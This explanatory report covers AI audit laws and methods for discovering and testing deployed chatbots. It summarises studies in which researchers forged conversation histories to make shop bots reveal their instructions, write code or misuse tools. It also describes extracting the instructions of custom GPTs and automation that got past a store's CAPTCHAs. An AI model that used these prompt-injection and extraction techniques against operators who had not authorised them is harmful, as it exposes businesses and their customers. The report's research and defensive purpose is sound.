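### Illinois makes audits compulsory

Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. Most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits start a year later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The audit duty applies to developers that build the most capable models and earned more than $500 million in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Only the state's attorney general can enforce it.

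McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026) describes the bill that the legislature passed. Under the bill, the developer hires the auditor, whose pay may not depend on the result. The auditor gets unredacted materials and reports on whether the developer has substantially complied. A summary by the technology distributor Carahsoft adds that the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and that the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days.

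The audit checks whether the developer has followed its safety framework, which the developer writes itself. If a developer promises in its framework to test each model before release for its ability to help with cyberattacks, an auditor can check that the tests took place. A developer that promised only to "consider" cyber risks would have an easier audit. Since developers must publish their frameworks, outsiders can at least criticise vague promises.

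Hartmann and colleagues would call this a second-party audit, because they reserve "third-party" for auditors who have no contract with the company. Much of what American lawmakers call third-party auditing does not meet that definition. As with any commissioned test, the auditor's wish to be hired again matters more than the label.

### Approved auditors in California, and a bill in Congress

California has concentrated on who is qualified to audit. AB 1405, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

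The other, SB 813, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to decide by 1 January 2028 how it will designate "independent verification organizations". Under the final text, reproduced on GovBuddy's *SB 813* page, the agency must consider an applicant's expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies it assesses. It must also draw up procedures for removing an organisation that, for example, misrepresents its work or has poor cybersecurity. Designated organisations will report each year to the agency and the legislature on their own methods and funding.

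SB 813 doesn't require audits. A company might still want one, because a court hearing a claim that its AI caused harm can treat the audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence. Unlike the Illinois law, SB 813 covers AI systems of any size, so the shop's plugin vendor could hire a designated organisation, but at market rates that may be more than most small vendors can afford.

An audit has costs besides fees. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of API credits, which OpenAI provided free, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, on the website of Senator Jerry McNerney's office. SB 813 deals with conflicts over payment in general terms, and the agency should count free computing as a form of support.

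Whitford (2026) reported in *Auditing pitch sparks US debate about how to hold AI companies accountable* that federal lawmakers have also been considering outside auditors. But the FRONTIER Act is still a bill, so it does not require any developer to give auditors access.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed an accord with President Trump. They agreed to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess their safety practices. The accord is voluntary, so a company that breaks it may face criticism but no fine.

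One advantage of the accord over the Illinois law is that companies can act on it immediately. When NPR wrote about the accord, it reported that no law required this kind of outside evaluation. Illinois had already passed its audit law, but the first audits were more than a year away.

Evaluators can lose testing time when access is voluntary. SecureBio recently disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days to evaluate its model Astra before release, but gave it four. A voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted suggests that at least 20 business days are often necessary. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that companies "have all the bargaining power" and that the law should specify how extensive evaluations must be. The Commission can set the terms of access itself,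 but an Illinois auditor will have to negotiate them with its client.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to employers that use software to screen people for jobs or promotion. An independent auditor must have checked the software for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates in advance that it uses the software. Cen and Alur criticised the law's vague data requirement.

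The auditor compares how often the software selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. The impact ratio for a group is its selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most-selected group. If the software selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.30/0.40, or 0.75. American employment regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the software.

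For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched 391 employers' websites for the required documents and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because many may not have used such software, and others may have decided that the law didn't cover how they used it.

The law applies only when software "substantially" assists or replaces a human decision. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other evidence. An employer whose recruiters give a candidate's score the same weight as the interview can therefore conclude that it doesn't need an audit. Outsiders can't see how recruiters weigh the score, so they can't tell whether an employer without an audit is breaking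 the law.

Nearly all the audits that Wright and colleagues found reported ratios above 0.8. This could mean that the software was mostly fair, but employers with worse results may have stopped using it or decided that they weren't covered. The published audits are therefore poor evidence about hiring software in general.

The city's enforcement didn't resolve the uncertainty. In *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), the New York State Comptroller's office reported that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. A better law would require every employer that uses such software to register it or explain in writing why it is exempt, so that inspectors would have a record to check.

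Illinois avoids part of this problem by using revenue, which is easier to verify than how much weight a recruiter gives a score. But its law reserves AI regulation to the state, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Chicago therefore probably couldn't pass its own version of New York City's law.

### The shop's bot and the uninvited researcher

The frontier AI laws of Illinois, California and New York State focus on the most capable models and the most severe harms, such as help with weapons of mass destruction, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. A chatbot that reveals customers' orders is harmful, but not on that scale. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* also excludes from its definition of catastrophic risk any harm from a model combined with other software if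 the model didn't materially contribute to the harm. A fault in the shop's plugin could easily cause harm of this kind.

Requiring every small shop to pay for a yearly audit would be unreasonable. The plugin vendors are a better target because each vendor's code runs on many websites, but none of these audit duties applies specifically to them.

These laws give uninvited researchers even less access. Article 40 of the DSA is the main exception, and the AI Act has no equivalent. Hartmann and colleagues propose giving civil society a formal role in European audits. NGOs and investigative journalists would qualify as vetted researchers, and the AI Act would give outsiders access to data and models, at least for high-risk systems. They also want public funding, a legal right to collect data from platforms automatically, and protection from hacking charges for people who audit in the public interest.

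The best argument for requiring access by law is that outsiders have found problems that official checks missed. The German payments company Wirecard passed several audits before journalists exposed it as a fraud. *Gender Shades* tested facial recognition software through ordinary commercial APIs, and several companies' products worked better for Black women afterwards. The US government's standards institute had regularly tested such software without measuring differences between demographic groups.

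Hartmann and colleagues accept that civil society groups may lack money and technical skill, and that any auditor can pick the measure that makes a system look worst. They reply that other researchers could quickly check a misleading result. Those researchers could do so only with the same access, so the reply is more convincing for a public API than for confidential data granted to a single project.

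The proposal to extend vetted access to journalists seems sensible if they meet the same data security rules. It would help someone investigating a large platform or a high-risk system. The shop's bot is neither, so a researcher testing it would still need the shop's permission or have to work out what the law allows without that permission.

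## Automated discovery of bots whose operators never asked to be tested

A researcher can find a shop's chatbot without contacting the shop. Chatbot plugins leave recognisable traces in web pages, app stores publish listings, and some model servers reply to anybody who connects. Collecting thousands of candidates this way is fairly easy, but it takes much more work to establish which are working bots and who runs them, and then to decide whether to send them anything.

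### From a marker to a list of websites

Automated discovery starts with a marker, a piece of text that appears in a web page's code only if the page uses a particular chatbot. For example, when a site installs a WordPress chatbot plugin, its pages load files from a folder named after the plugin, and anyone can see that name in the code.

To choose which plugins to look for, Kaya and colleagues first searched WordPress's plugin marketplace for "ChatGPT Chatbot", which returned 116 results. They dropped plugins with fewer than 50 installations, plugins that used no language model or only wrote articles, and plugins that they couldn't run themselves or customise with a website's own information, which left seven. They used search engines and comparison articles to find ten commercial plugins that work on any website. They left out customer-service platforms for larger companies, such as Zendesk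 and Intercom, which they considered less prone to the faults they were studying.

They then searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Its August 2024 edition covered 38.3 million registered domains, and 10,417 of them, or about one in 3,700, contained a marker. The researchers counted each domain once because a shop's chat window may appear on hundreds of its pages. This method can still overcount operators, such as a retailer with separate domains for five countries, or undercount them, such as when two university departments run their own bots on one domain.

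Such a list goes out of date quickly. The same search of the April 2025 edition found 17,474 websites, 68% more than in August 2024. Part of the increase comes from two plugins for which the paper gives no August 2024 figure. Without them, the increase is about 56%.

### How many of the bots work

A marker shows only that a page included the plugin when Common Crawl copied it. In September 2024, Kaya and colleagues checked 200 randomly selected websites from their list. Of these, 195 were online, 180 still had the marker, 162 showed a chatbot and 125 had one that answered. They couldn't automate the whole check, because plugins load in different ways and some ask for consent or an email address before the conversation starts.

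Of the 200 bots sampled, 125 worked, or 62.5%. The 95% margin of error for a proportion *p* in a random sample of *n* is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), or 6.7 percentage points here, so the true share was probably between 55.8% and 69.2%. Multiplying by 10,417 gives a best estimate of about 6,500 working bots, with a range of roughly 5,800 to 7,200.

WordPress plugins made up 42% of the sample but 34% of the full list. Only 39 of the 84 WordPress sites had a working bot, compared with 86 of the 116 sites with commercial plugins. Weighting the two groups by their share of the full list raises the best estimate to about 6,700, which is well within the range.

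An automated check of three popular plugins found working bots on 76%, 53% and 96% of their sites. Those rates imply about 4,700 working bots on these three plugins alone, so the overall estimate looks reasonable. But that estimate covers only the plugins the researchers searched for, and only autumn 2024.

A survey can give misleading results if the tester doesn't check which bots work. Suppose a tester sends a question about returns to all 10,417 websites and gets a wrong answer from 521 of them. The error rate is 5% across all the websites, but about 8% across the bots that work.

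### Finding out who runs a bot

The domain name leads to a website whose contact page often names the business, and the marker identifies the company that made the plugin. Writing to every operator would still take a lot of work, because the websites Kaya and colleagues found were in 93 languages. They belonged to local governments, universities, charities and international airports as well as shops.

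Finding out which company developed the model is harder. The researchers asked live bots for their knowledge cutoff, the date at which a model's training data ends, because it can help to identify the model. Most bots replied, but many of the dates came from documents or instructions that the website's owner had supplied. The researchers gave up on this method and ran their own experiments with models from three developers.

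### What reaches the operator

Each step of an investigation involves a different amount of contact with the operator.

| What the tester does | What reaches the shop | What the tester can learn | Example from Kaya and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads a stored copy of a page | Nothing, because the archive copied the page earlier | The page once included a chatbot plugin | 10,417 websites |
| Visits the website | An ordinary request for a page | The site is online and shows a chat window | 162 of 200 websites |
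| Sends an ordinary question | A message that the shop may have to pay for | The bot works, and what it knows | 125 of 200 websites |
| Sends an adversarial message | An attempt to make the bot break its instructions, which might also set off one of its tools | A particular fault affects this bot | 300 websites |

Testers can sometimes learn what they need without asking the bot anything. Kaya and colleagues counted bots that could use tools, such as web search or order tracking, by checking website page code, where the most widely used plugin revealed which tools each site had switched on. They didn't ask the bots because a question might set off a tool and change something on the website. In April 2025 they found 144 bots with active tools, including 42 with tools that the websites' own developers had added. They didn't test those 42 because they couldn't have learned how the tools worked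 without intrusive probing.

### What Kaya and colleagues tested on their own installations

The researchers found the plugins' main faults without attacking anyone's website. They installed each plugin on a private WordPress site, added product pages and watched the messages between the browser and the plugin. Eight plugins accepted forged conversation histories, and 15 mixed text written by strangers with the site's own text.

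They then simulated a shop that sells water bottles, using 35 product pages from a real manufacturer. They tried several attacks on 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with ten attempts for each combination of model, instructions and attack.

One attack was meant to make the sales bot write computer code. When the bot's instructions specifically forbade coding, no message sent as an ordinary customer succeeded. Messages forged to look like the bot's own still succeeded in 15% of attempts, and those forged to look like the site owner's succeeded in 24%. The 24% covers only OpenAI's models, because the others don't accept extra messages of that kind. A plugin that lets visitors forge messages can therefore undo much of the protection that the model's developer built in.

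Messages sent as an ordinary customer made the bots misuse a notification tool in 37% to 38% of attempts, regardless of how strict their instructions were. Every attempt on Google's models succeeded, and almost none on OpenAI's did. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so these rates are weak evidence about current ones. Ten attempts are also too few to show that an attack doesn't work, since one that fails all ten times could still have a true success rate of up to about 26%.

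These experiments showed that the plugins were faulty, but not how many real websites were exposed or how their owners had set up the bots, so Kaya and colleagues also studied live sites.

### What they sent to live websites

To find out whether strangers' text was already reaching real bots, the researchers randomly chose 100 online shops that had a working bot on the most widely used plugin. Of these, 41 let customers post reviews or comments, and 36 displayed them on product pages. The researchers asked each of the 36 bots up to five questions about why a particular customer had complained about a particular product. Thirteen bots gave specific details from reviews.

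Kaya and colleagues found that 13 of the 100 shops they sampled had left open a route an attacker could use, but they planted no reviews, so they didn't show that an attack would have worked. Given the sample size, the true share of exposed shops could be anywhere from about 6% to 20%. It could also be higher, because some bots refused to discuss named customers and the researchers checked only reviews and comments, while strangers' text can also reach a bot through contact forms or guest blog posts.

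The other live test was more aggressive. To make their simulation realistic, the researchers wanted to know what instructions owners really give their bots. They randomly chose 300 websites that used the same plugin and sent messages that exploited the forged-history fault to make the bots reveal their instructions. Simply asking worked on 1% of the bots, while forged messages worked on 55% or 56%, depending on whom they imitated. Altogether, 219 bots (73%) revealed their instructions.

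The researchers had no original instructions to compare these with. They counted a success when a reply contained at least three sentences that read like instructions, so a few bots may have made theirs up. The results are still plausible because 76% of the instructions closely matched a template the researchers already had, and 31% were exact copies. About 5% told the bot to collect personal details such as names, which also go to the plugin vendor and the model's developer. The website's owner may not have considered this.

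Kaya and colleagues relied mainly on the plugin's vendor for permission, and they don't report asking the websites' owners for consent. They chose the plugin partly because its vendor ran a bug bounty programme. Every request included their contact details, and their web page explained the research and how to opt out. They kept the data within the team and avoided lasting changes to the websites, apart from entries in the plugin's logs.

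Those owners probably had little real chance to opt out. The plugin sends chat messages to the vendor's servers, so an owner probably never saw the contact details attached to them, and the plugin's dashboard didn't show forged messages. The vendor had invited researchers to attack its software, but it probably couldn't consent for 300 customers, some of whom may have been paying by usage. The test of the 100 shops is easier to defend, because a curious customer might have asked the same question.

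### How the vendors responded

In October 2024, Kaya and colleagues told the makers of all eight affected plugins about the forged-history fault. Four replied within three days. By December, the maker of the most widely used plugin had moved message handling to its own servers and introduced stricter default instructions. That plugin accounted for about half of the roughly 8,000 affected websites.

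The maker of the second most popular plugin acknowledged the fault but said some of its features depended on modifying messages. Its plugin remained vulnerable, though it now records a warning when it detects a forgery. The other six makers either didn't reply or hadn't fixed the fault when the paper came out.

The researchers counted about 3,800 websites in August 2024 and 5,700 in April 2025 that used one of the seven plugins not fully repaired. That is an increase of about half, even though the largest vendor had fixed its own plugin.

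The researchers also told the two largest vendors about the risk from text written by strangers, but neither had acted on it. A third vendor promptly fixed a plugin that displayed the bot's instructions in plain text. A fourth had exposed its customers' OpenAI access keys, which would let a stranger use OpenAI's services at a website's expense, and only partly fixed the problem even after a reminder.

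### Crawling the GPT Store

OpenAI's GPT Store, which opened in January 2024, offers custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that anyone can set up with their own instructions, files and connections to outside services. OpenAI published no complete list of them, and *A First Look at GPT Apps* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that the store displayed only the top 16 in each of seven categories. The store still seems easier to search than the whole web, because every custom GPT has a unique identifier and runs on the same company's platform.

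Researchers therefore turned to unofficial directories. *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (Su, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) compared eight of them on 28 March 2024. The smallest listed 10,000 custom GPTs and the largest 798,000, while OpenAI claimed more than three million. Many of the unlisted GPTs may have been private, so other users couldn't search for them. A directory's own total may also be unreliable. One advertised 507,000 custom GPTs on its home page, but its categories contained only 323,000.

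Zhang and colleagues copied one directory's pages every week and got another directory's data from its owner. When they tried to reach the 10,000 most popular custom GPTs in February 2024, only 7,706 were still public. They asked those GPTs to reveal their instructions, and 6,920 did. They also recorded the 500 most popular GPTs each week, and after 21 weeks only 196 had appeared in every list. A survey of "the most popular bots" can therefore be out of date within months.

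A random sample avoids this bias towards popular bots only if the researchers test the whole sample. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* (2025), Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues randomly sampled 16,717 custom GPTs, about 5% of the 349,000 listed in an earlier crawl. Of these, 1,813 were no longer available. The researchers sent the rest seven kinds of adversarial prompts, such as a request for a phishing email, and concluded that more than 95% lacked adequate protection.

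The researchers say they tested 14,904 custom GPTs, but the results by category add up to only about 4,650. Most custom GPTs in the sample belonged to two groups, "Other" and "None", and the researchers tested only 200 from each. These groups made up less than a tenth of the custom GPTs tested, so the overall percentages mostly reflect the other categories. The results don't represent the whole store, though they are still worrying for the custom GPTs they cover.

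Platforms can also make crawling difficult. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Tracking GPTs Third Party Service*, found that the GPT store loaded some details only after a click and that its CAPTCHAs stopped ordinary automation software. The researchers got round both obstacles with a program that clicked fixed points on the screen, which let them read the privacy settings of 500 popular custom GPTs. Of these, 91 used outside services.

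Yan and colleagues didn't need to send those bots any messages, but they had to get past barriers OpenAI had put up against automated visitors. Ogundoyin and colleagues sent adversarial prompts using the kind of software these barriers were supposed to stop. The amount of contact with a bot is therefore a poor guide to whether the platform would object.

### Scanning for exposed model servers

Some models run on servers that have no website or store listing. Ollama is open-source software for running language models on one's own computer. Normally only that computer can reach the model, but changing a single setting can open it to the internet, according to Red Sky Alliance's *Silent Brothers*, a repost of research by the security companies SentinelOne and Censys. Scanners find these servers by trying many internet addresses and recording which ones respond as Ollama does, which doesn't require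 prompting the model.

The original report, SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, counts 175,000 such hosts in 130 countries. The researchers scanned for 293 days and made 7.23 million observations, an average of about 41 per host, but a persistent core of 23,000 hosts produced most of the activity. The 175,000 total includes every host seen during the scan, so fewer were probably reachable on any one day. Some were on home networks, where a computer's address can change, so the scan may have counted some computers more than once.

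NewMaxx (2026), a technology blogger, cites another estimate, from the security company Cyera, of about 300,000 exposed servers in May 2026. The number may have grown since the earlier scan, or the two companies may have counted differently. Neither figure is a count of bots, because an exposed server could be someone's home experiment that was never meant to answer strangers.

The hosts' owners are also hard to notify, because an internet address usually identifies the company that provides the connection, not the customer using it. SecurityWeek's *175,000 Exposed Ollama Hosts Could Enable LLM Abuse* reports that the hosts were spread across 4,032 networks, and The Hacker News (2026) reports that a little over 30% of them were in China. A researcher may therefore have to contact thousands of network companies, whereas a fault in a chatbot plugin can be reported to one vendor.

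Sending these servers a test prompt would use the owner's computing power, and the owner may not know that strangers can reach the machine. The prompt could also have side effects, because SentinelLABS found that nearly half the hosts supported tool calling, which can let a model run code or use other systems.

### What each method misses

| Method | What it finds | What it misses | What it reveals about the operator |
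|---|---|---|---|
| Searching stored web pages | Chatbots with a known marker in a public page's code | Bots behind logins, in phone apps or on messaging services; chat windows without a stable marker | The website, which often names the business |
| Crawling a store or directory | Publicly listed bots | Private bots, and any outside that store | The creator's name and sometimes a website |
| Scanning internet addresses | Model servers that respond to strangers | Servers behind a firewall, and bots that use a commercial model's API | Often only the network provider |

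Automated searches find some businesses' chatbots more easily than others, which affects which businesses come under scrutiny. Kaya and colleagues chose WordPress partly because its plugins are easy to detect. Other website builders, such as Wix, often run the chatbot on their own servers as part of a general chat feature, which leaves no distinctive marker. Common Crawl stores a page's original code, so a search can miss a chat window that a script adds after the page loads. A small shop with a cheap plugin is therefore much easier to find than a bank whose assistant appears only after customers log in, even though the bank's bot may handle more sensitive information.

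Checking 200 websites from the list can't show how many bots the list left out. To estimate that, a researcher could choose business websites at random and look for chatbots by hand. Suppose they check 1,000 websites and find 50 chatbots, 20 of which are on the list. The list would then contain about 40% of the chatbots on business websites, though with only 50 examples the true figure could be from about 26% to 54%.

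Even a careful search by hand would miss a bot that only logged-in customers can see. The tester might be able to open an account at an online shop, but not at a company whose chatbot is only for its staff. To test that bot, the tester would need the company to volunteer it or agree to give access.

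## Self-registration, and how it differs from automated discovery

When an operator volunteers its bot for testing, the tester doesn't have to work out who runs the bot or whether they would object. But the tester sees only the bots whose operators wanted a test.

### How a registration would work

No widely used service lets any operator enrol a live bot for testing by outsiders, so the steps below are a reconstruction from ordinary security practice. For the shop, they would be:

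1. The shop gives its legal name, its website and the plugin it uses, and names the person who is authorising the tests.
2. It proves that it controls the website and the bot.
3. It states the scope, for example the chat window and the order-lookup tool, with at most 1,000 messages a day.
4. It supplies two customer accounts with invented orders, so the tester can try to get one account's order from the other.
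5. It names a contact who can stop the test and receive the report.
6. It sets a date on which the permission ends.
7. It can withdraw earlier, in which case the tester stops and deletes the login details.

Without the proof in step 2, a rival could register the shop's bot and have somebody attack it. Jimenez (2026) describes a similar danger in *Agent Directory*, a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The draft proposes a directory where software agents register so that others can find them. By default, whoever registers a name first keeps it, and nobody else can change the entry. But a malicious registrant can still enter the address of someone else's agent and send traffic to it, which in a register for testing would mean attacks.

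The MCP Registry, a catalogue of tools that AI applications can connect to, already has a way to check who controls a domain. The publisher creates a pair of linked keys, keeps one private and puts the public one in a DNS TXT record, a short text entry in the domain's public settings. To log in, the publisher signs a timestamp with the private key, and the registry checks the signature against the public key. A stranger can't pass because they can't add a key to the domain's settings. Publishers can also put the public key in a file at a fixed address on their website, or log in through GitHub, a code-sharing site. Only the owners of an organisation's GitHub account can publish in its name.

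A domain check may not be enough for a chatbot. If the plugin vendor runs the bot on its own servers, a record on the shop's domain doesn't prove that the shop controls the bot. The tester could also ask the shop to add a random code to the bot's instructions, then ask the bot for the code in the public chat window. A stranger might pass this check by posting the code in a customer review, because many plugins mix reviews with the shop's own text. The tester should therefore require both checks.

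If the tester repeats the domain check before each session, the shop can withdraw by deleting the record. Other computers may keep a copy of the old record for an hour or more, so the shop still needs someone it can phone.

In the directory that Jimenez proposes, entries expire after 24 hours by default unless the agent renews them. This is a good way to remove agents that have gone offline, but daily renewals by a program aren't evidence that the owner still wants the tests, so a person should renew the permission for testing.

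### Singapore's testing sandbox

The nearest thing to a self-registration service is probably the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which the AI Verify Foundation runs with a Singapore government agency. Companies that have built or deployed a generative AI application can apply. The organisers assess the application and introduce the company to specialist testers, and the company chooses one after discussing the price. The company and tester then have three months to complete the tests and write a case study, according to the foundation.

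The Sandbox is more selective than an open register would be. An application must be live or about to go live, and testing it must teach the organisers something new about testing, so a second shop with an ordinary returns chatbot might not qualify. The test results stay confidential between the company and the tester. The public case study describes how the application was tested but omits the results, and the company can choose not to involve regulators.

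By May 2026 the Sandbox had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). One was a retail chatbot that answers customers' questions only from FAQs the company has approved. Confidentiality probably makes companies more willing to take part, but it also prevents customers from finding out how the chatbot performed.

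In the same month, Singapore announced a programme to accredit AI testers. This could help a small shop, which otherwise has little way to check a stranger's claim to be a competent tester.

### Registries that help software find agents

Most existing registries of agents and tools are instead meant to help software find a service and connect to it. The MCP Registry lists servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI applications to reach tools and data. The shop's order-lookup tool could be one of these servers, but its chatbot would be the application that uses the tool.

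A2A (Agent2Agent) is a standard that lets one agent give work to another. Each agent publishes an Agent Card, a file that describes what it can do, where to send requests and how to log in. Ghumare (2026) explains in *A2A v1.0* that the card is public, but the address that accepts work requires a login. A2A doesn't reveal the agent's model, tools or plans, so a tester who has read the card still has only black-box access.

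*A Survey of AI Agent Discovery Mechanisms* (Jimenez, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares 15 ways for agents to find each other and concludes that none covers every use it considers. One of these, the Agent Network Protocol, supports something like both self-registration and automated discovery. Agents can submit their own addresses to an indexing service, or the service can visit websites and collect descriptions of their agents.

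| Registry | What it lists | What stands behind an entry | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP Registry | Servers that offer tools and data | Proof of control over a domain or GitHub account | Finding and installing tools |
| A2A Agent Cards | Usually one agent per card, on the agent's own website | Control of that website | Deciding whether to send the agent work |
| AGNTCY Agent Directory Service | Agents sorted by skill, across linked servers | Signatures that reveal tampering | Finding an agent with a particular skill |
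| Microsoft Entra Agent ID | Agents in an organisation's own directory | Identities that the organisation manages | Controlling what each agent can access |
| NANDA Index | Agents, with claims about them | Cryptographic credentials for the claims | Checking claims before relying on an agent |
| Agent Registration and Discovery Protocol (IETF draft) | Agents' addresses and capabilities | A signature that proves control | Finding agents across organisations |
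| Agent Directory (IETF draft) | Agents' addresses and capabilities | A login, which doesn't prove control of the address | Finding an agent by what it can do |

Governments also keep public registers of AI systems. Amsterdam and Helsinki, for example, publish descriptions of algorithms they use, so residents can see what each one does and whom to contact about it. The EU AI Act provides for a database of high-risk systems, which would not normally include the shop's chatbot. A tester can use these registers to find the right person to ask for permission.

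### Why a listing isn't permission to attack

An operator that lists an agent is inviting people to use it. Atlassian's *Agent Card schema*, for example, explains that outside agents read the public card of the company's assistant, Rovo, before sending requests. A2A's *Agent Discovery* likewise describes cards as a way to decide whether an agent suits a task and how to word a request. A tester could reasonably use the card to write ordinary tasks for Rovo, but by publishing it Atlassian hasn't invited anyone to try to make Rovo reveal a customer's files.

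The MCP Registry's *Terms of Service* (2025) come closer to giving permission. Publishers agree that others may process the information they submit, for example by running automated security scans on their code. But scanning code doesn't require sending anything to a live server, and the terms don't give permission to attack one. They also forbid developers who use the registry from disrupting any associated servers.

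A listing is also weak evidence that anyone has tested a tool. The MCP Registry leaves security scanning to the sites that host the code and the marketplaces that reuse its listings. Its maintainers remove only illegal content, malware, spam and completely broken servers, according to its *Moderation Policy*.

Other registries do make testing a condition of entry. Agentic Community's *Security Scanner* describes software that scans each server at registration by default and disables those it flags as unsafe. Under the terms of Anthropic's directories, developers who submit software authorise only Anthropic to test it, and Anthropic may do so at any time. Developers must also have a way for other people to report vulnerabilities, and must investigate those reports with reasonable care.

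A register for testing would need terms specifying who may test the bot and how. Anthropic's terms show that this can be done in a few sentences.

### What robots.txt and security.txt signal

Many websites have a robots.txt file, which lists the pages the owner wants crawlers to avoid. A tester collecting web pages should follow it. But the file doesn't set how many messages a visitor may send to a chatbot, and under the standard that defines it, its rules are not a form of access authorisation. WordPress also generates a default version, so a small shop's file may not reflect any decision by the owner.

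A security.txt file gives researchers a contact for reporting vulnerabilities and an expiry date for the information in the file. Under the standard for these files, researchers should not take a file's presence as permission to test or its absence as a refusal. However, the file can link to a policy that gives permission. For example, the shop's policy could allow anyone to send its chatbot up to 200 test messages a day, provided they use invented personal details.

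Such a policy would serve much of the same purpose as a registration, without the shop having to approve each tester. But the shop would find it harder to control the total number of messages, since 50 testers could each send 200 on the same day. A registration suits tests that need login details or many messages.

The file covers only the domain where it appears. If the shop's chat window sends messages to the plugin vendor's servers, the shop's file doesn't cover those servers, so a tester should also read the vendor's policy.

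### Whose consent counts

As with a commissioned test, the shop can consent only for itself. A reasonable rule is that each company can agree to tests of what it controls and to burdens that fall on it. Under that rule, the tester needs different permissions for different tests.

| Test of the live bot | The shop | The plugin vendor | The model developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 ordinary questions about returns | Yes, because it may pay for the replies | Only if the test breaks the vendor's terms | No, if the questions comply with its terms |
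| Forged messages that exploit the plugin | Yes, because they could make its bot misbehave | Yes, because they attack its code | Only if the content breaks its rules |
| Attempts to get instructions for a weapon | Yes, because it could lose its account | Yes, if the messages pass through its servers | Yes, because they attack its model's safeguards |
| Thousands of messages an hour | Yes, because its website could fail | Yes, if the messages pass through its servers | Yes, if they exceed its limits |

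Every test needs the shop's consent because the live bot runs on the shop's website. The last test also needs the host's consent if the traffic could affect the host's machines. If a plugin connects directly to the developer, hostile messages arrive under the shop's access key, so a developer that objects may suspend the shop.

None of these companies can consent on behalf of a customer whose order the tester might see. Using invented orders solves most of this problem, but a successful attack could still expose a real order.

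A vendor's bug bounty is a harder case. Kaya and colleagues relied mainly on one when they sent forged messages to 300 websites. The vendor's permission may have been enough, since the messages went to its servers, the flaw was in its code, and only the vendor could repair it. Asking every website owner would also have taken a long time.

But the researchers were after the instructions that the owners had written, possibly at some owners' expense. To offer its customers' bots as targets, a vendor would need authority from those customers, for example through a contract that says bounty researchers may send each bot up to 50 messages at the vendor's expense, unless the owner opts out. A clause that few owners read would be weak consent, though the limit on messages and costs would make the test easier to defend. (Whether a bounty protects the tester from legal action is a separate question.)

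The vendor can avoid most of these difficulties by setting up a demonstration shop with invented products. Testers could find flaws like the forged-history fault there without involving any customer. They would still need the real shop's consent to find out whether its bot reads last year's returns policy.

A vendor could also help its customers register. Jimenez lets a platform register agents on behalf of others, but does not specify how the platform proves it has permission. A plugin vendor could solve this by asking each owner for permission on the plugin's settings page and recording who agreed.

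### Registered and discovered bots compared

| | Registered bots | Discovered bots |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The operator gives written permission, though other companies may also have to agree | Finding a bot gives the tester no permission beyond ordinary use |
| Coverage | Volunteers only, but they can include bots behind a login | Many more operators, but only bots that leave public traces |
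| Depth of access | Can include instructions, logs and test accounts | Usually only the chat window |
| Warning to the operator | The operator knows the dates and the methods | None, unless the tester gives notice |
| Realism | The operator can prepare the bot or treat test accounts differently | The tester sees what customers see, unless the site blocks automated messages |
| Cost | The tester must check each registration, and the operator spends staff time | Bots are cheap to list but expensive to verify, and the operator may pay for messages it didn't expect |
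| Repair | A named contact is waiting for the report | The tester has to find someone, who may not reply |

Registration can reduce the problem with realism. Suppose the shop also lets the tester open a few ordinary accounts without telling it which ones they are. If the bot answers all 300 questions correctly for the test accounts but gets 15 of the same questions wrong for the ordinary accounts, the difference is very unlikely to be luck, and the shop may be giving the test accounts better service. The shop must agree to this check in advance, and the tester should stay within the agreed number of messages.

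It is harder to fix the coverage. No amount of access to registered bots tells the tester how the others behave.

### How volunteers distort the result

Suppose 10,000 shops have working chatbots and 500 of them register. A tester examines all 500 registered bots and finds that 10, or 2%, fail. If 20% of the other 9,500 bots, or 1,900, would fail the same test, the true failure rate is 1,910 out of 10,000, or 19.1%. A tester who used the register to describe all shops would underestimate the failure rate by a factor of almost ten.

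Let *s* be the share of bots that register, *r* their failure rate and *u* the failure rate of the rest. The overall rate is *sr* + (1 − *s*)*u*, which here is 0.05 × 0.02 + 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.191. Recruiting more volunteers doesn't necessarily correct the register's figure. If half the shops registered and the two failure rates stayed the same, the overall rate would be 11%, but the register would still show 2%.

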